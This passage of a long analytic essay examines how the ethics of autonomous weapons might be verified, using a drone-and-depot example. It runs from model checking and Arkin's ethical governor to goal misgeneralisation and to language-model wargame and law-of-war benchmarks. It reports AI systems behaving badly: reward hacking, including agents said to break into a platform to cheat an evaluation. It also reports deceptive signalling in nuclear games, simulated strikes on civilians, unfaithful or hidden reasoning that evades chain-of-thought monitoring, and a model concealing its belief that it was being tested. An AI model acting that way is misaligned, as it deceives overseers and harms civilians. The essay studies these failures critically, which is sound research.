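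*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and the same two colleagues, explains how this can work for an aircraft. An unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. If it turns left, it may damage itself and hit the runway lights. If it turns right, it may damage itself and hit an airport worker. If it goes straight on, it may hit a manned aircraft. The programmers have ranked these harms by seriousness, and the agent turns left after comparing the plans by the worst harm each one risks, then by the next worst.

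In another scenario, an intruder aircraft keeps matching the agent's attempts to avoid it. Here the researchers proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated one of its ethical concerns, every plan it had not yet tried violated a concern at least as serious. Each proof took less than half a minute and covered 54 states.

An agent using this ranking could not judge whether an attack was proportionate, because the ranking records whether a plan risks harming people but not how many. A strike expected to kill one civilian would rank the same as one expected to kill fifty. The proof also takes the ranking as given. If an army ranked "fail the mission" as worse than "harm a non-combatant", the depot drone would bomb the depot despite the family next door, and the checker would confirm that it had chosen the most ethical option. But the researchers assumed that their aircraft would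 operate only in civilian settings, where few people would defend such a ranking.

### Why the property is stricter than double effect

The word *bad* appears in the central property only as something the agent expects to happen, so it doesn't matter whether the harm helps the plan succeed. The property therefore keeps the drone grounded in variant B as well as variant A, even when the depot is valuable enough for the doctrine of double effect to permit the strike.

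An engineer might relax the property by redefining *bad* as "harm to non-combatants that is excessive relative to the military advantage". The drone could then carry out some attacks like variant B, but also variant A whenever a surrender was valuable enough to outweigh the family's deaths. To prevent that, the engineer would need to add another property, for instance that the drone never intends a non-combatant's death.

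But the plan in variant A need not list anyone's death as a goal, so the programmers would also have to record the purpose of each step and which of its effects the plan depends on. This seems feasible because a BDI agent's plans are explicit, but the central property doesn't require it.

Beliefs in these proofs are also all-or-nothing. If the drone's software estimates a 40% chance that the house will collapse, someone has to decide whether this counts as believing that it will. *Verifying autonomous systems* lists probability as the most important addition, and suggests proving that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. For an armed drone, this could be stricter than the original property, because holding fire will almost always be the option least likely to kill a non-combatant.

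### A program that has never heard of civilians

Suppose the programmers leave out the belief rule and every mention of non-combatants. The drone then bombs whatever it is ordered to bomb. It never believes that a strike will harm a non-combatant, because nothing in its code can produce that belief. The property □(A fire ⇒ ¬B strike_harms_noncombatant) is therefore true in every run, and the model checker finds no errors.

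Gwendolen makes this easy to overlook, because it treats anything missing from an agent's beliefs as something the agent does not believe. For example, the rescue robot's code has it conclude that an area is empty unless it knows of a square that it does not believe to be empty. If someone forgot to give the robot a map, it would know of no squares, so it would conclude that the area was empty and that it could leave.

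One safeguard is to ask the checker to prove a claim that should be false, that the drone *never* believes a strike will harm a non-combatant. If the proof succeeds, the drone cannot form the belief on which the original property depends, so that property holds only trivially. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a situation in which the drone does recognise the danger.

A better solution is to let the drone fire only if it believes that there are no non-combatants in the blast area. Dennis and colleagues proved a similar property for a car with adaptive cruise control, which accelerates only if it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. For the drone, the property would be □(A fire ⇒ B no_noncombatant_in_blast_area). A drone with no information about non-combatants would never form this belief and so could never fire, unless its programmers let it infer from the absence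 of any report that an area is clear, as the rescue robot does. This requirement would make the drone less useful to an army, since the drone would often be unsure who was in the house.

None of this settles what should count as harm. Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask which properties a system for ethical reasoning should have, and argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that the system is correct. They describe two broad kinds of ethical property from their own work and challenge other researchers to approach the question more systematically. They still regarded the choice of what to prove as an open problem more than a decade after their 2013 article.

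### The parts that supply the beliefs

In variant C, the recognition software labels the family as guards. The model checker tries every combination of inputs, including the one in which the camera reports only armed guards. In that case the drone fires, but the checker finds no error because the drone did not believe it was harming a non-combatant. *Verifying autonomous systems* would call the agent "innocent".

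Trying every input gives some protection against bad information. The cruise control agent kept to its rules even when its sensors reported that the driver was braking and accelerating at once. Whatever the depot drone's camera reports, a verified agent will not fire while believing that the strike will harm a non-combatant. But an enemy who can alter the camera's output, or a recognition program that often makes mistakes, can still lead it to kill one.

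In their main set of aircraft checks, Webster and colleagues assume that the sensors are always accurate. They state this assumption openly, and other engineers can test the sensors separately. An army that buys a drone may be tempted to treat the assumption as part of the result. It may even have an incentive to leave the drone badly informed, because a drone with a sharp camera will notice a family and wait, while one with a blurred camera will strike on time. Both drones satisfy the property, since neither chooses harm it foresees.

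Beliefs about what an action will do can come from outside the agent too. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, Fisher explains that separate, lower-level modules produce plans and the agent chooses among them. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the planner also labels each plan with the ethical concerns the plan might violate.

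In variant A, a planning module could work out that killing the family would make the garrison surrender, and offer the agent a plan labelled "fire on building 2; surrender likely". Because the label does not mention the family, the agent could choose this plan without believing that it will harm anyone. The reasoning that makes variant A a case of intended harm would have taken place in an unverified module. The agent would not have intended the harm, but the drone as a whole would have killed the family as a means of making the garrison surrender. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) considers a component that predicts the results of a robot's actions, but even a verified component would need accurate information about who is in the house.

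### How far the proofs can grow

Planning is done outside the agent partly because proofs get harder as the agent grows. Fisher told MIRI that an agent's rules stay fairly easy to read as their number grows, but that the methods for proving things about them "do not scale so well". He said formal verification of very large agents would probably be infeasible, so the aim was to keep the agent as small as possible. He hoped a problem needing 100,000 nodes in another kind of system might need only 1,000 rules, or even 100, in a BDI agent.

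The satellite checks show how quickly the time needed grows as more failures are considered. When no thruster could fail, a check covered 33 states and took ten seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, a similar check covered 16,609 states and took an hour and nineteen minutes. For one more demanding property, the researchers allowed for failure in only one thruster, because including the others would have taken too long. They stated this restriction clearly, but it means that a check of "every combination of inputs" can cover only the combinations the engineers had time to include. A drone that receives twenty yes-or-no facts about a village could face 2^20 combinations, or just over a million, with each observation.

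Work on checking ethical decisions was still at the prototype stage in 2025. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) automatically build a simplified model of an autonomous system from the actions it must, may and must not take, and use a model checker to test its decisions. They did this partly to find out whether the computation is feasible.

Cheaper proofs would let engineers verify larger agents, perhaps with the planner included, but the engineers would still have to define *bad*.

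## Components that veto unlawful attacks

Proofs about a drone's decisions need a program that engineers can read, and they get harder as the program grows. An army could avoid both difficulties by leaving the drone's aims unchanged and adding a smaller component that checks each attack the planning software proposes and blocks those that break coded rules. The planning software could then be of any kind. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the best-known such component between 2007 and 2009. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast.

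### How the governor decides

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It receives the proposed action, data from the robot's sensors, a set of coded rules, and intelligence from the military's network. The recognition software labels each possible target with a class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a degree of certainty. Before the mission, someone sets the minimum certainty at which the robot may act on a label.

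From this information the governor produces short statements, for example that the target is inside the zone where the robot may attack. It then compares them with the rules, each of which is a prohibition or an obligation. The prohibition that protects cultural property looks like this:

```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

If both parts are true, the governor blocks the attack. Prohibitions taken from the law of war stay in the robot's memory from one mission to the next, while the rules of engagement can change with each mission.

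The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, such as a rule that it must attack enemy convoys. It therefore holds fire by default. In a paper published by UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin explains that these obligations come from a human commander. If the programmers forget a prohibition, the governor may let through an attack that the law forbids, whereas forgetting an obligation means the army fails to attack a target.

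An attack that passes both checks goes to a program that estimates collateral damage. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every position from which the drone could release it. For each position that breaks no prohibition, it estimates the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties among non-combatants, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest figure and checks whether the collateral damage is acceptable for a target of that importance:

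| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the damage is too high, the program tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not attack. Arkin's team made up the values in the table for their demonstration, and an army would have to choose its own. The table's top rating permits any amount of harm to civilians, but the legal rule of proportionality has no such exemption.

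The team named this step after Walzer's principle of double intention, which asks soldiers to keep foreseen harm as low as they can. The program only has to keep harm under a limit, so its search stops at the largest weapon that passes. If the commander rates the depot 5, the drone may drop a 500-pound bomb without testing whether a small missile would destroy the depot and spare the family.

### The funeral and the convoy

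Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft that they had set to attack every enemy it identified. They gave the targets a necessity rating of 2.

In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. This seems like the right result, but it had nothing to do with the mourners, and that prohibition would not have applied if the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field.

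In the other, the aircraft found an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. Some release positions would have damaged the hospital, so the program rejected them and searched until it found one that spared both buildings. The bomb could still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor allowed the attack because a rating of 2 permits low collateral damage. Those deaths would be foreseen harm, as in variant B of the depot case, where the drone bombs the depot even though it predicts that the house will collapse.

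In both scenarios the aircraft had already identified the enemy correctly, and the team called accurate identification a major assumption of their research. In variant C, where the recognition software labels the family as guards, the governor would receive the same wrong label as the rest of the drone and would let it fire if the label came with enough certainty.

Arkin has never presented the governor as ready for use. The summary of his 2007 report, which Schneier (2008) quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, describes these first steps as "very preliminary". When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US Defense Department intended to use the work, Arkin replied that one would have to ask the department.

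### Could a governed robot behave better than a soldier?

Arkin compares robots with the soldiers they would replace, and does not expect perfection from either. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) describes the survey evidence behind this comparison, an official US Army study of the mental health of soldiers returning from Iraq. The study found troubling attitudes towards Iraqi civilians, including tolerance of abuse and torture.

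Fear explains some unlawful killing. A soldier who cannot tell whether the man in a doorway is armed may shoot, because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, move closer or risk being shot, so it has no need to "shoot first". Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, adds that robots may come to have better sensors than people, and that engineers can build them to be free of anger. He also thinks robots could avoid people's habit of fitting new information to what they already expect, which many believe contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

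He thinks robots could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". The unsolved problems he lists include distinguishing targets on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. In his UN paper, he guessed that battlefield use was a decade or two away.

Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, finds it hard to imagine a better moral reason for adopting such weapons than reducing avoidable harm. But he thinks Arkin underestimates how hard it is to follow the law. With rare exceptions, soldiers who break the law of war can understand what it requires, while machines so far cannot. Some rules are too abstract to follow without that understanding. For instance, "treat people with respect" implies countless specific rules, which a person works out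 as situations arise.

A programmer has to do that work in advance. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that engineers can code an abstract term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. The governor's rule about landmarks is an example. The law protects cultural property because of its value to people, but the program has only a list of places and a measure of the target's distance from them.

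The survey supports only half of Arkin's comparison, since it contains nothing about how often a governed robot would kill the wrong people. Robots might commit fewer atrocities than soldiers but make more mistakes, and civilians would care about the total harm from both.

### Simulating each action first

A component that only vetoes is also limited to judging the actions that other software proposes, as Bremner, Dennis and colleagues observe in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. Arkin's governor could stop the drone from bombing the depot while the family is at home, but it could not send the drone to warn them.

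The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a component that also looks for ways to protect people. Their "consequence engine" is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It simulates each action the robot could take next and predicts what will happen to the robot and to anyone nearby. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, illustrate it with a person walking towards a hole. The engine scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

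| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into her, because a minor collision is better than a fall.

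The team tested this with small wheeled robots, one running the engine and others standing in for people. The "hole" was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions.

In the first trial the robot was alone, and it avoided the hole every time. In the second, one "human" headed for the hole, and the robot intercepted it in every run. In the third, two "humans" headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both three times, and neither 14 times.

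In many runs of the third trial, the robot turned towards one "human", then the other, and could end up too late to save either. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine runs continuously, so the robot can change its decision every half second. The successful rescues depended a good deal on chance. The "humans" never started at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one first, and the robot was already on its way before the engine detected danger to the other.

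Dithering matters less for a component that can only block attacks, because a drone that keeps reversing its decision to fire does not fire. Protecting people is harder because doing nothing can be the worst option.

The experiments also left out the problem of perception. The robot got everyone's position from an overhead camera system, and the researchers had programmed the position of the hole in advance. Winfield wrote in 2025 that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

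### What the model checker could prove

In 2015, Dennis, Fisher, Winfield and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could search exhaustively. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two "humans" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

They proved that the robot always reached its own destination, but could not prove that the "humans" never fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the "human" in danger. They did prove the narrower claim that if the robot ever believed that a "human" was in danger and that it had a safe path to him, it never afterwards believed that he had fallen in. Using a second tool, which calculates probabilities, they found that the first "human" never fell, while the second fell with a probability of 0.71875.

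They then tested the engine on its own with four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes, making 2^16, or 65,536, cases. The engine chose an action that it predicted would leave a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action.

Although the engine provably chose the least harmful action each time, one of the "humans" still fell into the hole nearly 72% of the time. This happened because the robot's first move, made before it could detect that anyone was in danger, was to a far corner on the way to its own goal, which put the hole between it and the second "human". The engine considers only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless-looking move will leave only bad options later. A drone could make a similar mistake by attacking guards at the depot gate. That attack might be lawful, but if the survivors took cover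 in the house, every further attack on them would endanger the family.

Bremner and colleagues later built a version for small humanoid robots that can generate its own protective actions, and verified the module that chooses between them. They note that the robot's behavior also depends on the distances it treats as dangerous, and that a high setting for its own safety could make it more likely to protect itself.

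### Double effect in a formal logic

None of these components examines *why* a robot proposes an action. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord (2017) tried to include that by coding the doctrine in a logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their program checks the doctrine's usual conditions, and requires the total benefit minus the total harm to exceed a set number.

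The hardest condition to code is that the harm must not be a means to the good effect. The proposed solution is to delete every statement in the program's description of the world that mentions the things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows from the remaining statements, the harm was a means to it.

The program was tested on two trolley problems. In one, an agent saves two people by switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a third. In the other, the agent pushes the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. The program approved the switch and rejected the push, and the two cases differed only on the condition about means. Each check took about half a second or less.

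The depot case gives similar results. In variant B, the bomb would still destroy the depot if the family were not there, so their deaths are a side effect. In variant A, the drone kills the family to make the garrison surrender. Without the family, the garrison would have no reason to surrender, so the program would reject the attack. It would do so even if the plan's stated aim was only to make the garrison *believe* the family was dead, as long as the description included what the missile does to people indoors. The program is therefore a better check than searching the plan for an intention to kill.

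But the result depends on how the programmer describes the harm. Suppose the description of variant B records the harm as "missile 1 kills the family". The program would then also delete every statement about missile 1, including the one that says it destroys the depot, and would wrongly conclude that the deaths were a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and gives odd results when the harm and the good effect involve the same objects.

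Someone must also give the program, in advance, a value for every good and bad effect, the facts about what causes what, a list of forbidden actions, and the agent's intentions. The intentions cannot simply be derived from the values. The paper gives the example of two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but only one complies with the doctrine, because the other has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can.

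They consider this kind of check impossible for a system whose inner workings nobody can read. The system could report its own intentions, but the check would then depend on those reports being honest. Their logic also had no way to handle uncertainty. Two years later, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) still only sketched ways to automate parts of the proofs.

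### Protective machinery in the wrong hands

To protect people, a robot has to predict what they will do and what will harm them. Those predictions are just as useful to someone who wants to cause harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe three experiments in which humanoid robots played a simple guessing game. They found it "remarkably easy" to turn a robot that helped its partner into one that competed with her or worked against her. They conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse and that laws and oversight are needed.

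In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield writes that he once thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but is no longer sure. Because someone could tamper with a robot's ethics, he now questions whether safety-critical machines such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all. A simple veto carries less of this risk than a consequence engine because it needs fewer predictions about people, but an enemy who captures the drone can still remove the veto.

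### A lawful attack with an unlawful aim

When Arkin's governor blocks an attack, it sends the planning software the rule that the attack would have broken, so that the software can make a new plan. Suppose the depot drone's planner is trying to frighten the garrison into surrender by killing the family. It proposes firing on the house, and the governor blocks this because a rule protects homes. The planner then proposes bombing the depot at night, when the family is sure to be at home.

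The depot is a military target, and the commander has ordered its destruction. If the commander has also given it a high enough rating, the expected deaths fall within the permitted limit. The governor searches for a better weapon or release position, but the exploding munitions will reach the house wherever the bomb comes from. It does not search for a better *time*, so it approves the attack. Scanlon would not object to ignoring the planner's aim. But the drone has killed the family to force a surrender, which is intended harm.

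If engineers verify the governor and ensure that every command to the weapons passes through it, a veto can still guarantee that the drone will never carry out an attack that breaks the coded rules according to its data. This guarantee could hold for any planner, including one that nobody understands. It would establish which attacks the drone is permitted to make, but the planner could still intend harm to non-combatants whenever the rules left a way to cause it.

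## Learned systems, whose aims are not written down

A veto does not determine the planner's aims, and in a modern weapon the planner may be a neural network. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it produces a label, a sentence or a command. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person, by starting with random values and repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs score better.

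The proofs that Fisher and Dennis promised for BDI agents rely on a limited number of possible situations and an explicit list of goals, and a network has neither. A network connected to a camera could receive more different pictures than any computer could try, although cleverer methods avoid part of this problem. The network's file contains millions or billions of weights, none of them labelled as a goal, and nobody has found a way round the missing list.

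### What mathematics can prove about a network

Researchers can prove some things about networks, most often that a small change in the input will not change the output. The trick is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a toy recognition network takes two measurements of a person, x₁ and x₂, and computes:

```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
score = 2h₁ − h₂
```

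If the score is above zero, the network labels the person a non-combatant. For a woman with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. If each measurement could be wrong by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then h₁ is at least 0.3 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. The calculation shows, without testing any of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges, that no error of that size can change her label.

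Practical tools use tighter versions of this calculation. They can handle image networks with millions of weights if the permitted changes are small, typically too small for a person to notice.

Some proofs establish more. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 small networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that networks they checked would not recommend "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and closing in, within set ranges of distance and speed. They could state that condition easily because the networks' inputs were distances, angles and speeds. An engineer could not prove in the same way that the depot drone never fires on a house with a family inside, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels amount to a family in a house.

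Even with such a description, the proof would be about when the network fires, not what it intends. A network can pass a stability check and still have a terrible goal. A planner that fires on the house whenever the deaths would force a surrender, as in variant A of the depot case, passes if small sensor errors don't change its choice. The family would probably prefer a proof about firing to one about intentions, if anyone could supply one. At present, engineers can supply neither for a network that works from camera pictures.

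### Why training does not settle the aim

Designers can choose what to reward without knowing what the system is aiming at, because training changes the weights according to what the system does. Two systems that behave identically in every training situation earn the same score, no matter how differently they would behave elsewhere.

The CoinRun agent described earlier learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, because both earned the same reward in training. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before, but it did not pursue the aim its designers intended (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Putting the coin in a random place in even a few per cent of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

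Suppose engineers train the depot drone's planner in simulation, adding points when a garrison surrenders and deducting points when a missile hits a civilian. If the simulated civilians are always outdoors, a planner that spares civilians and a planner that only avoids hitting figures in the open will earn identical scores. Only the second would fire on the house. The engineers can fix this by putting some families indoors, but they have to think of it first, as they do for every other feature that happened to accompany civilians in training.

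A system can also learn to aim at the score itself, which is known as reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, gives as its main example in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) an incident from July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The drone's equivalent would be to learn to avoid *recorded* civilian deaths. A planner with that aim might behave perfectly in a simulator that records every death and much worse in a place where deaths go unrecorded.

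### Inferring the aim from behaviour

Behavioural tests need no access to the weights, so inspectors can use them on learned systems. The test that Ward and colleagues devised, which guarantees an outcome and then checks whether the system still acts to bring it about, is one example. Another approach is to ask how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, imagine an agent that tends to do whatever serves the goal, and tune the strength of that tendency until the imaginary agent matches the real system as closely as possible. They then compare its predictions with random guessing. In units of bits:

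goal-directedness = average of log₂(probability predicted for the action taken) − log₂(1 / number of options)

Suppose a drone repeatedly chooses between two options, and 90% of the time it takes the one that serves the goal. The best-fitting imaginary agent also takes that option 90% of the time, so the score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) + 1, or about 0.53 bits. The score would be 1 if the drone always took that option and 0 if it chose at random.

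A measure like this can only compare goals that somebody has proposed, and only in situations where those goals lead to different actions. On the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same moves, so they get the same score. If no trial gives a drone the chance to kill families to obtain a surrender, the measure cannot show whether it would.

A system's conduct can also change sharply with circumstances that seem to have little to do with its aim. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was largely passive and lost every match against the other two models. With a deadline, it won 75% of its matches and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. GPT-5.2 played only about a dozen matches against other models,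 and Payne measured escalation, not harm to civilians. Still, an inspector who had seen only the games without deadlines would have misjudged how GPT-5.2 behaves in a crisis.

### Language models in simulated wars

Language models already help to choose targets in war. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) report in *Testing the Limits* that the United States used language models, alongside other AI tools, to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets there in the first 38 days. Humans approved the strikes, at least nominally, so the weapons were not autonomous. But the planner in the depot drone could be the same kind of model, and several researchers have tested how such models treat civilians.

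Knowledge of the rules is the easiest thing to test in a model. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military sources: the law of war, the rules of engagement and an ethics regulation. One question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes the attack illegal and that civilians who die incidentally have no protection. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

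GPT-4o did much worse when it had to act. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

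LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one of these strikes in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in each simulation, so such strikes were rare, perhaps one action in seventy for LLaMA-3.1, but a standard of "never" requires that there be none. The expected harm from each strike also rose as a crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks, and the average for the targets chosen rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

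The list of actions named the targets, so a model that chose "refugee camp" had been told what it was attacking. These strikes were therefore not accidents like variant C, in which the drone mistakes the family for guards. But this doesn't establish what the strikes were for. The models were playing states with assigned ambitions, and half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison. He collected the models' written reasons for their choices but left analysing them to later research. Someone could apply Ward's test by rerunning a crisis in which the enemy is certain to give up whether or not the camp is bombed, and seeing whether the model still bombs it.

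A more recent experiment, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and more realistic cases. Nine models recommended what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law drew up checklists for each legal principle, and three language models used them to judge the answers by majority vote. The table shows the percentage of applicable legal limits that each model named and the percentage of its decisions that complied.

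| Model | Legal limits named | Decisions that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% |

The bottom three are small models that can run on a laptop. They often approved direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without any sign of recognising that the law protects them. The larger commercial models more often misjudged proportionality. Across all nine models, disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%.

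The difference between large and small models matters for weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link has to run its model on board. Engineers often make models fit by storing each weight less precisely. When Li and colleagues cut the precision of Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits to 4, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. We can therefore infer little about a compressed copy in a drone from evidence about a full-sized model in a data centre.

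Li and colleagues found that the models that named more legal limits also complied more often. They conclude that most violations came from failing to recognise a limit, not from deliberately breaking it. That is plausible, but averages for whole models cannot establish it. Every model complied more often than it named the limits, so some of the compliance probably came without any mention of the rule. In other cases, a model could have named a limit and then broken it. To test the conclusion, one would have to check each violation to see whether the model had first stated the law correctly.

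The scores at the top of the table are also less precise than they look. Li and colleagues compared the three judging models with human experts on 27 scenarios, and individually the judges agreed with the experts in 85% to 93% of them. The judges therefore erred about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 broke the law, which it did in 8% of its decisions. All three judges were also among the nine models being tested.

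Shoker and Dorsey object that companies mostly test their models in controlled, static settings, which reveal little about how the models would perform in a targeting cell where officers have seconds to check each suggestion. They want tests of the whole arrangement, including the people, the data and the pace of work. An autonomous drone has no officer checking its suggestions, but the speed at which it operates and the gaps and contradictions in its data would still differ from test conditions.

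### Asking the system, or reading its reasoning

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can answer a question about its aims, but Shanahan and his co-authors warned that the answer may be only a line that suits the character the model is playing. Announced intentions can also be false. In Payne's games, the models publicly declared what they would do each turn and then privately chose an action, and they sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack.

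Their private reasoning was more revealing. Payne made the models assess the situation and predict the opponent's move in writing before they acted, and some of these notes describe how the opponent might misread a signal and how to exploit that. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend watching this text for "the intent to misbehave". They warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how companies build models could ruin it.

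How much a check of a model's written reasoning misses depends on whether that reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If the hint led a model to switch to that answer, its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Models can answer such short questions with little written reasoning, so the reasoning may be more reliable when a task is too hard to do without it.

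That exception is shrinking as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Written reasoning can, however, affect what a model does. When Li and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of the five models that had one, compliance with the law of war rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The models often checked in writing whether a target was a protected site before recommending a strike. Asking a model to list the legal limits first could therefore be a simple precaution, even if the list reveals little about the model's aims.

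A planner's written reasoning tells an inspector more when it states a harmful aim than when it doesn't. If the depot drone's planner wrote "the garrison will give up once the family is dead" and then fired on the house, few people would doubt that it was following variant A. If it wrote only "building 2 is the best target", the inspector would learn very little, because the planner could have worked out the rest without writing it down.

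### Reading internal activity

As a network works on a problem, its layers produce lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, try to work out what these numbers represent. If they could do this completely, they might find something in a network like the list of goals in a BDI agent, and perhaps revive the idea of a proof.

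Two leading teams have set that ambition aside for now. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team had hoped to break networks into understandable parts and describe how these produce behaviour, but according to Lindsey, a complete account has proved difficult. The team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

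Translating activations into words has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One turns a set of activations into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The team used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported the finding.

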